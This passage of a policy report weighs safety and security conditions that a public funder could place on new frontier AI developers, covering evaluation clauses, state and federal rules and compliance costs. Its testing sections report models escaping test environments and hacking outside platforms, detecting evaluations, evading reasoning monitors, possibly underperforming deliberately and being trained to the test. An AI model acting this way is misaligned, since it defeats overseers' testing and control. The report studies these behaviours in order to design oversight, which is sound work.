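Once a developer publishes its weights, guarding its own copies is pointless, as RAND notes. Theft matters only in the period between training and release. For these recipients, the most important part of the condition is the decision to publish, and the contract could handle it in five steps:

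1. The developer says in its application which models it intends to publish.
2. It protects each model at the level that the forecast requires, and adjusts the level after testing.
3. It tests the model with its safeguards removed, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.
4. It publishes only if the model stays below a fixed ceiling for each dangerous ability and adds little to what downloadable models can already do.
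5. If the model fails, the developer keeps the weights private at the required level. It can still sell access through a service with safeguards, or publish a weaker model.

The fixed ceiling in the fourth step limits how far a series of small increases can add up. If the only rule were that each release may be up to 10% more capable than the last, ten releases could raise the limit 2.6-fold. A funder that normally requires recipients to publish their models also needs to waive that requirement when a model fails the test.

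Open models trail closed ones by only three months, so the funder must decide quickly when a developer wants to publish a model that matches the frontier. A 30-day wait would use up about a third of that model's lead over other downloadable models.

The gap also limits what a refusal can achieve, because another developer may publish a similar model within months. In cybersecurity, a six-month delay is still useful, since software companies can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. The same delay helps less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences usually take longer to prepare. For biological risks, a refusal does much more good if other open developers face the same ceiling.

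## Writing the condition on safety evaluation

Test results determine how well a developer must guard its weights and whether it may publish them. The contract must therefore specify how the developer gets those results and what it must do after a bad one. Vague wording can leave a gap in any of six places.

| Choice | Wording that leaves a gap | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The funded model | Every model that the developer or a related company trains during the award, including modified versions of other companies' models |
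| Dangers | Serious risks | Named dangers, with a test for each |
| Timing | Before release | At set points in training, before wide internal use and before release |
| Tester | The developer, or a firm it picks | A tester the funder appoints |
| Access | The public version | A version without safeguards, with records of its reasoning |
| Response | The developer sends in a report | A required step for each possible result |

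METR found that company policies most often cover biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Some also cover mass persuasion, or models that copy themselves to other servers. A small developer cannot test for everything, so the tests required should depend on its field. For example, Twig Bio's model for designing microbes needs a biology test far more than a persuasion test.

A test just before release comes too late to prevent some accidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The clause should therefore require tests during training, on machines with no route to the internet.

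Testers need a version of the model without safeguards because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They also need time to try different instructions and tools. Only seven of the 12 policies METR compared include a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities, fewer than for any other element it counted.

The clause also needs a baseline for measuring danger. In the policies METR quotes, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Under Meta's wording, a developer could argue that its model adds no danger because a rival's model already gives the same help. OpenAI's fixed baseline prevents that argument, but more models will cross the threshold as the technology improves.

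### Why a duty to test is not enough

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, s the chance that tests detect the danger, and a the chance that the developer then fixes the model or holds it back. The chance that it releases a dangerous model is:

p × (1 − s × a)

Suppose the risk before testing (p) is 10% and the tests catch 70% of dangerous models (s). If the developer ignores every bad result, the risk stays at 10%. If it acts on one bad result in five, the risk falls to 8.6%, and better tests that catch 90% of dangerous models would reduce it only to 8.2%. If the developer instead acts on nine bad results in ten, the risk falls to 3.7% even with the original tests. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a funder should settle how the developer will respond to bad results before paying for better tests.

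A duty to test can still do some good by itself. Careful developers will act on the results, and publishing a bad result may embarrass a careless developer. But a condition should mainly change what careless developers do, and an entrant short of money has strong reasons to release a model despite a bad result.

Payment should depend on how the developer responds to the results of a safety evaluation, not on its score. If a bad result stopped the next tranche, the developer would want the tests to be weak. The contract could instead continue support while the developer deals with the problem.

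| Result | What the developer must do | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| Below every threshold | Nothing more before release | Continues |
| Unclear | Repeat the test with a second tester | Continues |
| Above a threshold, but the safeguards work | Raise weight security and offer the model only as a service with those safeguards | Continues |
| Above a threshold, and the safeguards fail | Hold the model back until a repeat test succeeds | Pays only for work on safety and security |
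| Developer releases without testing, or despite a bad result | Withdraw the model if possible | Stops, and the funder can reclaim past support |

### Process clauses and results clauses

Some conditions tell a developer which procedures to follow, and others forbid a particular outcome. A process clause might read:

> The Developer publishes a safety framework before the Funder pays the first tranche. It lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the test for each, and the safeguards required after a bad result. The Developer follows the framework and reports serious incidents to the Funder within 72 hours.

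A developer could technically meet this condition by setting thresholds that its next few models will not reach, or by promising only "appropriate" safeguards. It could also rewrite the framework just before a difficult release. To prevent this, the funder should approve the thresholds and any later changes, and require at least one threshold that the next model might cross.

A results clause might read:

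> The Appointed Tester tests the Model without safeguards. If novices using the Model complete over 10 percentage points more of the Test Tasks than novices using 2021 tools, the Developer may release it only as a service whose safeguards the Tester has approved.

A developer could technically comply with this condition by submitting an early or weakened version of the model, or by training it on similar tasks until its test results no longer showed its full capabilities. It could also call its launch a "preview" for "partners" and argue that it is not a release. The contract should therefore define release as access for anyone outside the company other than the testers. The testers should also record a digital fingerprint of the model file and check it against the version the developer later releases.

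Most contracts will need both results clauses and process clauses. Results clauses suit dangers, such as hacking, that have an accepted test. Experts disagree more about how to measure whether a model might escape human control, so a process clause with outside review is more realistic for that danger.

Governments find process commitments easier to obtain. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment in September 2026. The commitment focuses on independent audits and internal controls, and leaves the companies to regulate themselves. A funder could put similar promises into a contract under which a developer that broke them would lose its support.

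### What a funder can borrow

A funder can take wording for several parts of the clause from company policies. METR found that thresholds for dangerous abilities, conditions for halting a release, and a schedule for testing each appear in nine of the 12 policies. All 12 have some form of internal or external oversight. But companies can rewrite these policies, so a funder should copy the text it wants into the contract instead of citing the policies.

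Companies that follow the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI divide risks into tiers. According to METR, the tiers must be measurable and must refer to what a model can do, and they may also refer to its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when left to itself. A model that can break into computers but never tries without instructions needs different safeguards from one that sometimes does so unprompted. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A funder could apply the code's terms to entrants whose models are too small for the Act's strictest duties.

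Under earlier testing agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI were to give NIST, the parent body of the testing centre CAISI, access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. The UK AI Security Institute also tests leading companies' models, sometimes with safeguards switched off.

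A funder could require each recipient to sign an agreement of this kind, with two additions. The government tester should send its findings to the funder, which might otherwise never hear about a danger the tester found. The developer should not release the model until the funder has replied. The tester's access to the model after release is also worth copying, because users often discover abilities that the first testers missed.

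### California's SB 53 after a year

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, turned many voluntary promises into legal duties. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This total includes any fine-tuning, a useful rule for entrants that build on an existing model. A developer must publish a short report with each new model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

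Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover extensive internal use as well as release, and the developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Few publicly funded entrants would reach that revenue, and even the hypothetical award of 50 million GPU-hours would fall short of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A contract with similar terms would therefore add protection even in California.

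SB 53 lets companies set their own standards. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, developers need only describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

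According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), OpenAI agents broke out of containment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. California said this did not meet its threshold for reporting incidents. Most kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or at least $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A theft of model weights counts only if someone is hurt as a result. A funder needs to hear about thefts and escapes before they cause harm, so its contract should require reports of both, and of near misses.

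Outsiders also have little evidence about how well the reporting works. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests and that legislators may receive redacted copies. The state's first summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

California has since moved towards stricter rules. Governor Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety plans in September 2026, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed laws creating a framework for independent verification bodies and a registry of AI auditors. Under proposals in a November state report, which have not yet been adopted, California would set the baseline standards itself, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have the power to order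 emergency shutdowns.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the original approach as a first step. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong, so a law should first make companies produce evidence and let the government check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The risk of getting early rules wrong is a good reason for a legislature to be cautious about rules that bind every company. A funder can be stricter, because developers choose whether to apply and the funder can revise its terms for each round of awards.

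### Executive Order 14409

The federal government's main testing scheme concerns hacking. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
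2. Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Just Security points out that the order does not expressly state what the 30 days are for. The order also does not require a developer to change or delay a model that does badly in the test.

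In practice, the government has had more influence than the order suggests. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is therefore voluntary "in name only". The think tank is a critic of the administration, and outsiders can't be sure how much the controls on Anthropic influenced OpenAI. But OpenAI had an obvious reason to cooperate after seeing a rival lose access to its market.

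The rules are also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its voluntary framework in August. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found it still unpublished in mid-October. The framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An entrant cannot plan around a threshold it has not seen. A funding contract should therefore state the threshold and the consequences of crossing it, even if the test questions stay secret.

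The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for giving the NSA director authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is flawed, no outside expert can notice. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and resources, but a classified test could stay classified.

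A public funder has an even stronger reason to separate these roles. Its officials want their programme to produce a successful company, and the government may own shares in that company. An independent body should therefore set the threshold, and a separate tester should apply it. The funder would enforce the consequences written into the contract.

A funder could also make participation in the federal scheme a condition of support. The Congressional Research Service identifies developers' freedom to decline as one gap, which this condition would close. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so the funder would still need tests for biological and other dangers. Government systems that hold details of many unreleased models are a tempting target for thieves, so the contract should set security requirements for the testers too.

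### How much a pass proves

A model that passes a test may still be dangerous, partly because testers can make only a limited number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent. It would have a 61% chance of never succeeding in a 50-attempt test, but a criminal who ran it 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The clause should therefore specify the number of test attempts, based on how many a real attacker could make.

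Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar problem in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). It replayed a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know whether they would behave as well in ordinary use.

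In a test of behaviour, a bad result is therefore much stronger evidence than a good one. A contract can let a failure stand until the developer fixes the problem, but it should treat a pass as provisional. Testers should report how often the model mentioned being tested, and the developer should keep monitoring the model after release. In a test of ability, a model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly, so testers should repeat the test if the model scores lower than an earlier version and they can't explain why.

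Abilities can also jump between versions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so the result overstates what they could do against a well-run company. But a funder relying on GPT-5.6 Sol's score would have had little warning of the jump.

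A pass should apply to one version of a model and expire when the developer trains it further or gives it powerful new tools. Counting how many steps of an attack a model completes gives earlier warning than recording only success or failure. If a model must complete 32 steps to take over a network, for example, the contract could require stronger safeguards once it reaches step 20. Where to set that threshold would be a judgement, because a model may stay at one step for months and then complete the rest after a single update.

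Developers can also improve a score without making the model safer in general. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) tested several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but did not improve its results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalised better, and reduced the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

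If a tranche or a release depends on one known test, the developer has a strong incentive to train for it, and may do so by accident if the questions are in its training data. The funder should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. It should also pay for a separate audit that uses different methods, and require the developer to disclose any training data that resembles the test. If the model passes the test but does badly in the audit, the contract should treat the result as unclear and delay release until a second tester has examined the model.

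## Do safety conditions shut out new developers?

Guards, access logs, outside testers and weeks of waiting all cost money. Critics of safety rules argue that these costs are about the same for a startup as for OpenAI, and that the rules therefore protect the leading companies from the competitors that governments are paying to create.

### The fixed-cost argument

When Anthropic's chief executive called for binding rules in November 2026, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objected that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The costs are fixed because writing a safety framework or designing a test for biological weapons takes about as much work at a small developer as at a large one.

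The hypothetical entrant discussed earlier would spend $18 million to comply. That is 9% of a $200 million annual budget and 0.09% of a $20 billion one, so the smaller company would spend a share of its budget 100 times larger. But some compliance costs grow with size, because a large developer has more data centres to guard, more staff to vet and more models to test. The last column of the table assumes complying costs $10 million plus 4% of the budget. All the figures are illustrative.

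| Annual budget | Share spent if the whole $18 million is fixed | Share spent if the cost is $10 million plus 4% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 90% | 54% |
| $200 million | 9% | 9% |
| $1 billion | 1.8% | 5% |
| $20 billion | 0.09% | 4.05% |

With the mixed cost, the $200 million company's burden is only about twice that of the $20 billion company. The objection therefore depends on how much of the cost is fixed. It is most convincing for a company with a $20 million budget, which could not pay either bill.

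Published estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act do not settle whether safety conditions shut out new developers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both cite compliance costs of up to €400,000 for some AI systems, or up to 17% of a system's cost. The 17% figure dates from 2021, before the Act became law, and neither figure is specific to frontier models.

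The two figures also imply very different compliance costs at the frontier. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at around $100 million. A €400,000 compliance bill would add about 0.5% to that, while 17% would add $17 million, close to the hypothetical $18 million. If compliance always cost 17%, large and small developers would carry the same relative burden, so the fixed-cost argument would fail.

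Waiting also costs money. Sacks also warned that an AI regulator would create "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* A company with a $200 million annual budget spends about $16 million every 30 days. A startup with no product loses no sales while it waits, and its staff can do other work, but it still has to pay them. A funder can limit this cost by giving its testers a deadline.

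The second part of the objection is that established companies help write the standard. They have staff to send to committees and have often already paid for the measures they recommend. A rule that separate teams must build, test and approve each model costs a company of 2,000 people very little, but a company of 30 might have to hire more staff. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict security standards may favour well-resourced companies and keep smaller ones out of the market. A funder that borrows clauses from established companies' policies should check whether a small company could carry them out.

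### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The best measurements of how such rules affect young companies come from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Companies that handle EU residents' personal data must protect it, get consent, and let people see and erase their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

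Investment in European startups fell relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect in 2018. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman of venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019. European ventures had 26.1% fewer deals a month than they would have had if they had followed the US trend, and ventures up to three years old had 30.3% fewer. Some of the effect faded after six months. The method assumes that the two markets would otherwise have moved together, so any other shock to European technology in 2018 would distort the result.

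*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compares industries that rely heavily on data with industries that do not, which removes shocks that hit all European industries equally. Funding rounds with American investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2% in the data-reliant European industries, relative to the others, and American investors led fewer of the deals. An AI entrant that raises money abroad could have similar trouble if foreign investors cannot tell what its security conditions will require.

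Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out more than a third of existing apps and cut launches of new ones by 47.2%. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app.

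The first of these findings is doubtful. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was purging outdated and low-quality apps at the time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from its store in one day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the total number in its store fell only slightly in the following months.

The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps roughly halved in Apple's store too. The decline began before May 2018, and they attribute this early start to developers anticipating the law. A maturing market could produce the same pattern, and they had no unaffected apps for comparison because the law applies to companies worldwide.

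The new apps that were lost also seem to have included good ones. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. If developers could have predicted which apps would succeed, higher costs would have deterred only the ones that few people wanted. A funder that expects safety conditions to deter only the weakest AI applicants may therefore be mistaken.

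Estimates of the law's effect on profits are less consistent. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), a working paper by the economists Frey and Presidente, estimated that the law cut exposed companies' profits by 8% on average. It put the loss at almost double that for small technology companies and found large ones relatively unaffected. Tech Monitor's report on the same research gives different figures, with profits down 4.6% at large IT companies and about 12% at small ones. The later journal version reports a much smaller fall of 2.1% in technology companies' profits, and no fall in sales.

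Johnson (2024) reviews the wider research and concludes that the law harmed smaller companies more than larger ones and made the market for data services more concentrated, while the evidence on innovation is mixed. Together, the studies give good reason to think that compliance costs can deter new companies, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

### How well the evidence carries over

An app may cost only a few thousand dollars to build, so a lawyer's fee can make it unprofitable. A new frontier developer's largest costs are training and computing hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of this year's frontier training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the capital cost of a 100,000-GPU cluster at $3–5 billion. The $18 million compliance bill is about 0.4–0.6% of the cluster's cost.

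The burden can also be measured by how long it delays a developer. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that puts its whole budget into training would fall about four weeks further behind the leaders if it lost 9% of that budget, and about eight weeks if it lost 17%. Either delay could matter in a close race, but neither would keep out a company that could otherwise afford to compete.

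GDPR also reduced some companies' income by restricting the data they could use for advertising. In the German survey, 38% of developers that relied on advertising reported lower revenue. Requiring developers to guard model weights has no similar effect on sales, though requiring them to delay a release does.

The evidence on investment probably applies to frontier AI developers better than the evidence on apps does. Jia and her co-authors suggest that some investors held back because they did not know what would count as compliance. A founder seeking $200 million faces the same difficulty if a funding agreement requires "appropriate" security, or if the government can raise the requirements without limit. Defining the next security tier in advance would reduce this uncertainty, and so would capping what the developer must pay for unexpected changes.

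FedRAMP and the Pentagon's cybersecurity clause for contractors are closer in form to conditional support, because a company can avoid them by giving up federal business. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict terms in a similar scheme for AI could deter developers from taking part. But a company that needs the government as its first large customer is less free to refuse them than one with thousands of private customers.

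### Do the large labs want rules that shut out rivals?

VandeHei and Allen report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on advanced AI within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Sacks replied that Anthropic's plan was "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping rules to serve their own interests, for example by making compliance too expensive for competitors.

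Some critics question the labs' motives. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that the labs' warnings come as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. If these arguments are right, the labs have a reason to seek protection, but a rule that they profit from can also make people safer.

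The text of a proposal is better evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's plan and found that the plan specified preemption (federal law overriding state law) in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors. If Congress adopted such a plan as written, OpenAI could escape state rules before the system to replace them existed.

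The charge of shutting out new developers fits Anthropic's proposals less well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to critics in August that the company tries to write rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. He cited the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 and tests that are stricter for frontier models than for those catching up. He also argued that AI concentrates power mainly because it needs so much computing power, whatever the rules.

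Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It also opposes preemption unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest measures it proposes. On paper, these terms burden Anthropic more than they burden a startup.

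Critics doubt that the thresholds will protect new companies for long. Lawfare notes that startups dispute that such laws shield them. An Anthropic official told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching the threshold, but the magazine pointed out that a few well-funded ones might. *Sovereign by necessity?* projects that single training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, so any new developer that keeps up will soon cross Anthropic's spending threshold. It would then have the same duties as the leading developers but far less revenue to pay for them.

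Kahn argues that safety rules and competition can coexist. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour laws, although he concedes that large chains probably find compliance easier. Restaurants are a weak comparison because thousands of people can afford to open one. His other example, the car industry, is closer to frontier AI. That industry is fairly concentrated, but he thinks regulation is not the main reason.

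Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. A funder can follow the same principle without deciding whether the labs are sincere. Officials can take technical advice from leading labs, ask entrants what each clause would cost them, and accept other methods that give the same protection. If a clause is expensive for entrants and the leading labs already satisfy it, officials should ask for evidence that it reduces risk.

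### Can a funder avoid the problem?

**Developers can refuse the conditions.** A funding condition binds only the companies that take the money, whereas GDPR bound every company that handled Europeans' data. Refusing is a realistic option for a company that can raise private capital but less realistic for one that cannot, and any company that refuses may have to compete with subsidised rivals.

An award as large as the hypothetical $100 million can cover the cost of compliance, but the typical awards in Canada and the UK cannot, because they are worth only one or two million dollars. If the funder pays these costs separately, it has less money for other applicants. A $1 billion programme could make ten awards of $100 million, but only eight if each came with another $18 million for security and testing.

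**Duties can rise with capability.** Suppose a startup spends $2 million on basic security when its budget is $50 million, and $18 million on stronger security when its budget reaches $500 million. Security takes about 4% of the budget at both stages. Phasing in the duties this way works better than imposing the full cost at the start, provided the company can raise more money before its model becomes dangerous.

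The threshold needs care, because a sudden jump in duties gives companies a reason to stay just below it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes how high costs combined with heavy fines encourage companies to obey the letter of the law while avoiding as much of its substance as they can. A developer could start from a model trained with less compute than the threshold and improve it with a lot of extra training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes that the rules also cover a smaller model if the extra training used more than 15% of its original compute. For a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that much extra training would cost over $15 million, so this rule should rarely affect small companies.

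*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds two reasons not to use training compute as the only threshold: compute does not reflect how widely people use a model, and a compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve.

**Certification can help an entrant win customers.** A bank or government agency may trust a well-known company without proof, but a startup has no such reputation, so an independent certificate helps it more. If the certificate costs $3 million, it pays for itself once it brings in $10 million of extra sales at a 30% profit margin.

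These figures are also illustrative, and the benefit depends on customers recognising the certificate. If each agency or country asks for a different one, the startup has to pay for several. Once customers insist on a certificate, it also becomes a barrier for companies without one. A funder could reduce both problems by accepting existing certificates that cover the same risks and paying only to test for risks they leave out.

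### The cost of exempting entrants

Exempting entrants is the simplest way to spare them the cost, but it can leave dangerous models unprotected. A startup could spend $100 million to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the compute threshold in Anthropic's proposed rules. If its revenue were below $500 million and its research budget below $1 billion, the rules would not apply to it. A thief could do as much harm with its model as with an equally capable one from a covered company. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capability, which would close this gap.

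The table uses the earlier risk calculation to compare exempting an entrant from the conditions with losing it. As before, the entrant's own risk is 10% without conditions and 2% with them, and its entry lowers the risk of a shared failure by 1.5 percentage points. The table gives the net change in risk, weighted by how severe a shared failure would be compared with an accident or theft at one developer. Negative numbers mean less risk.

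| Severity of a shared failure | Entrant joins without conditions | Entrant accepts conditions | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | +7.7 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Five times worse | +1.7 | −5.7 | 0 |
| Ten times worse | −5.8 | −13.2 | 0 |

In the first two rows, an exempt entrant is worse for safety than no entrant, so conditions are the better choice even if they are likely to drive the company away. In the last row, an exemption makes sense only if the chance that conditions would drive the company away is more than about 56%. The table leaves out other benefits of competition, such as lower prices, which could justify taking more risk. Like the earlier calculation, it assumes the company would not reach the frontier without public support.

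Sacks also worried about the many small custom models that businesses build for their own use. Most of these need no frontier-level conditions, and a programme for frontier entrants would not cover them. But size alone is a poor reason for an exemption. Safety advocates have long warned, as VandeHei and Allen note, that people can download some smaller models and customise them until few safeguards remain.

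Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to the risk a company poses and its capacity to meet them. A funder can apply this to a new developer by reducing paperwork before it reduces protections. A company of 30 people could file a five-page security plan instead of a 100-page one and use a standard set of tests instead of designing its own. But if its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company should still have to protect the model's weights as well as a large company would.

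## Supplying security and evaluation instead of only requiring them

A company of 30 people will struggle to protect its model weights as well as a large company does, but a government can do some of the work for it. The government could test the company's models, check the backgrounds of its staff, try to break into its systems, or let it train in a secure public data centre. This is in-kind support, which means services instead of money. The company still has to meet conditions, but doing so costs it less.

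### Why companies buy too little protection

Most of the harm from stolen weights falls on people outside the company. Suppose that $12 million of the hypothetical entrant's $18 million compliance bill pays for guarding its site and network, and that this cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $100 million, the protection is worth only $5 million to it, so it will not spend the $12 million. If a theft would also cost outsiders $1 billion, the protection is worth another $50 million to them. In general, a company buys protection only if:

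r × L > K

Society gains whenever r × (L + E) > K, where r is the reduction in the chance of theft, L is the company's own loss, E is everyone else's loss and K is the cost.

A government could close this gap with a rule or a cash grant, but supplying the protection itself makes more sense when several developers can share it. If a public data centre costs $40 million to secure, plus $2 million for each developer that uses it, ten developers could share it for $6 million each, half the $12 million each would spend alone. With fewer than four developers, sharing would cost more than protecting each one separately. In-kind support also makes sense when the government has something that companies cannot buy, such as secret intelligence about foreign hackers.

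Some services are much easier to share than others.

| Service | Cost of helping one more developer | What a government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Open testing tools | Almost nothing | Expert knowledge of weapons and attacks |
| Threat intelligence | Little, apart from briefings | Secret reports on foreign hackers |
| Secure data centre | The chips and power that the developer uses | Experience of guarding classified systems |
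| Evaluation team | Weeks of specialists' time | Experience with rivals' unreleased models |
| Penetration testing | Months of a team's time | Methods that foreign spies use |
| Staff vetting | A separate check on each person | Police and intelligence records |

### Secure public data centres

In 2025, IFP wrote that no data centre for training AI had reached SL4, the RAND security level that should stop most operations by state hackers. Governments have long run secure computers for classified work, but those machines did not need the speed and scale of an AI cluster. IFP proposed that the US Defense Department build and run a pilot SL4 cluster, both for its own AI projects and to develop good practice. If the pilot worked, the government could build a similar cluster for new developers.

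Until recently, builders of AI data centres had little official guidance on security. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that US policy mostly treated these centres like any other data centres, with no separate security requirements. In 2026, NIST released the first draft of its recommendations, which analyses the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their defences, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

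Public computing programmes have so far concentrated on access. The US National Science Foundation, for instance, launched a centre in September 2026 to help researchers get computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). No public cluster appears to promise entrants a stated RAND security level.

### Special compute zones

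IFP's *Special Compute Zones* is the most detailed plan for trading public help for security. The zones would be where companies can get power quickly, such as on federal land and at retiring coal plants. The government would speed up permits and finance under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. The security terms would start from the strictest federal standards for defence contractors and cloud suppliers.

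Several agencies would also help directly. The Energy and Defense Departments could help design the clusters, and the NSA could advise on likely attacks. Intelligence agencies could track equipment shipments and inspect devices before they enter the building.

The offer is attractive because waiting for power is expensive. IFP put the capital cost of a data centre at about $45,000 per Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and the cost of electricity at only about 5% of that. A company that bought 100,000 chips and waited a year for power would waste about $1.1 billion, so it might accept costly security rules to avoid the wait. A 2009 federal programme for electricity grids set a precedent for this bargain by requiring every recipient to have a cybersecurity plan.

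The government may already have given away some of its bargaining power. According to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan*, federal support for qualifying data centres can include loans, grants, tax incentives and exemptions from lengthy environmental reviews. A company that can already get these benefits has less reason to accept security terms in return for them.

### Testing defences and sharing intelligence

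US agencies already offer free penetration tests, in which a team tries to break into an organisation's systems, but mainly to defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Mitch and colleagues recommend extending them to frontier developers. Government testers can use secret intelligence to imitate foreign spies, and they can test for longer. A team from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) spent eight months testing one federal agency, whereas commercial tests usually last two or three. The results can also help other organisations. In 2023, the NSA and CISA published common weaknesses that their teams had found in large organisations.

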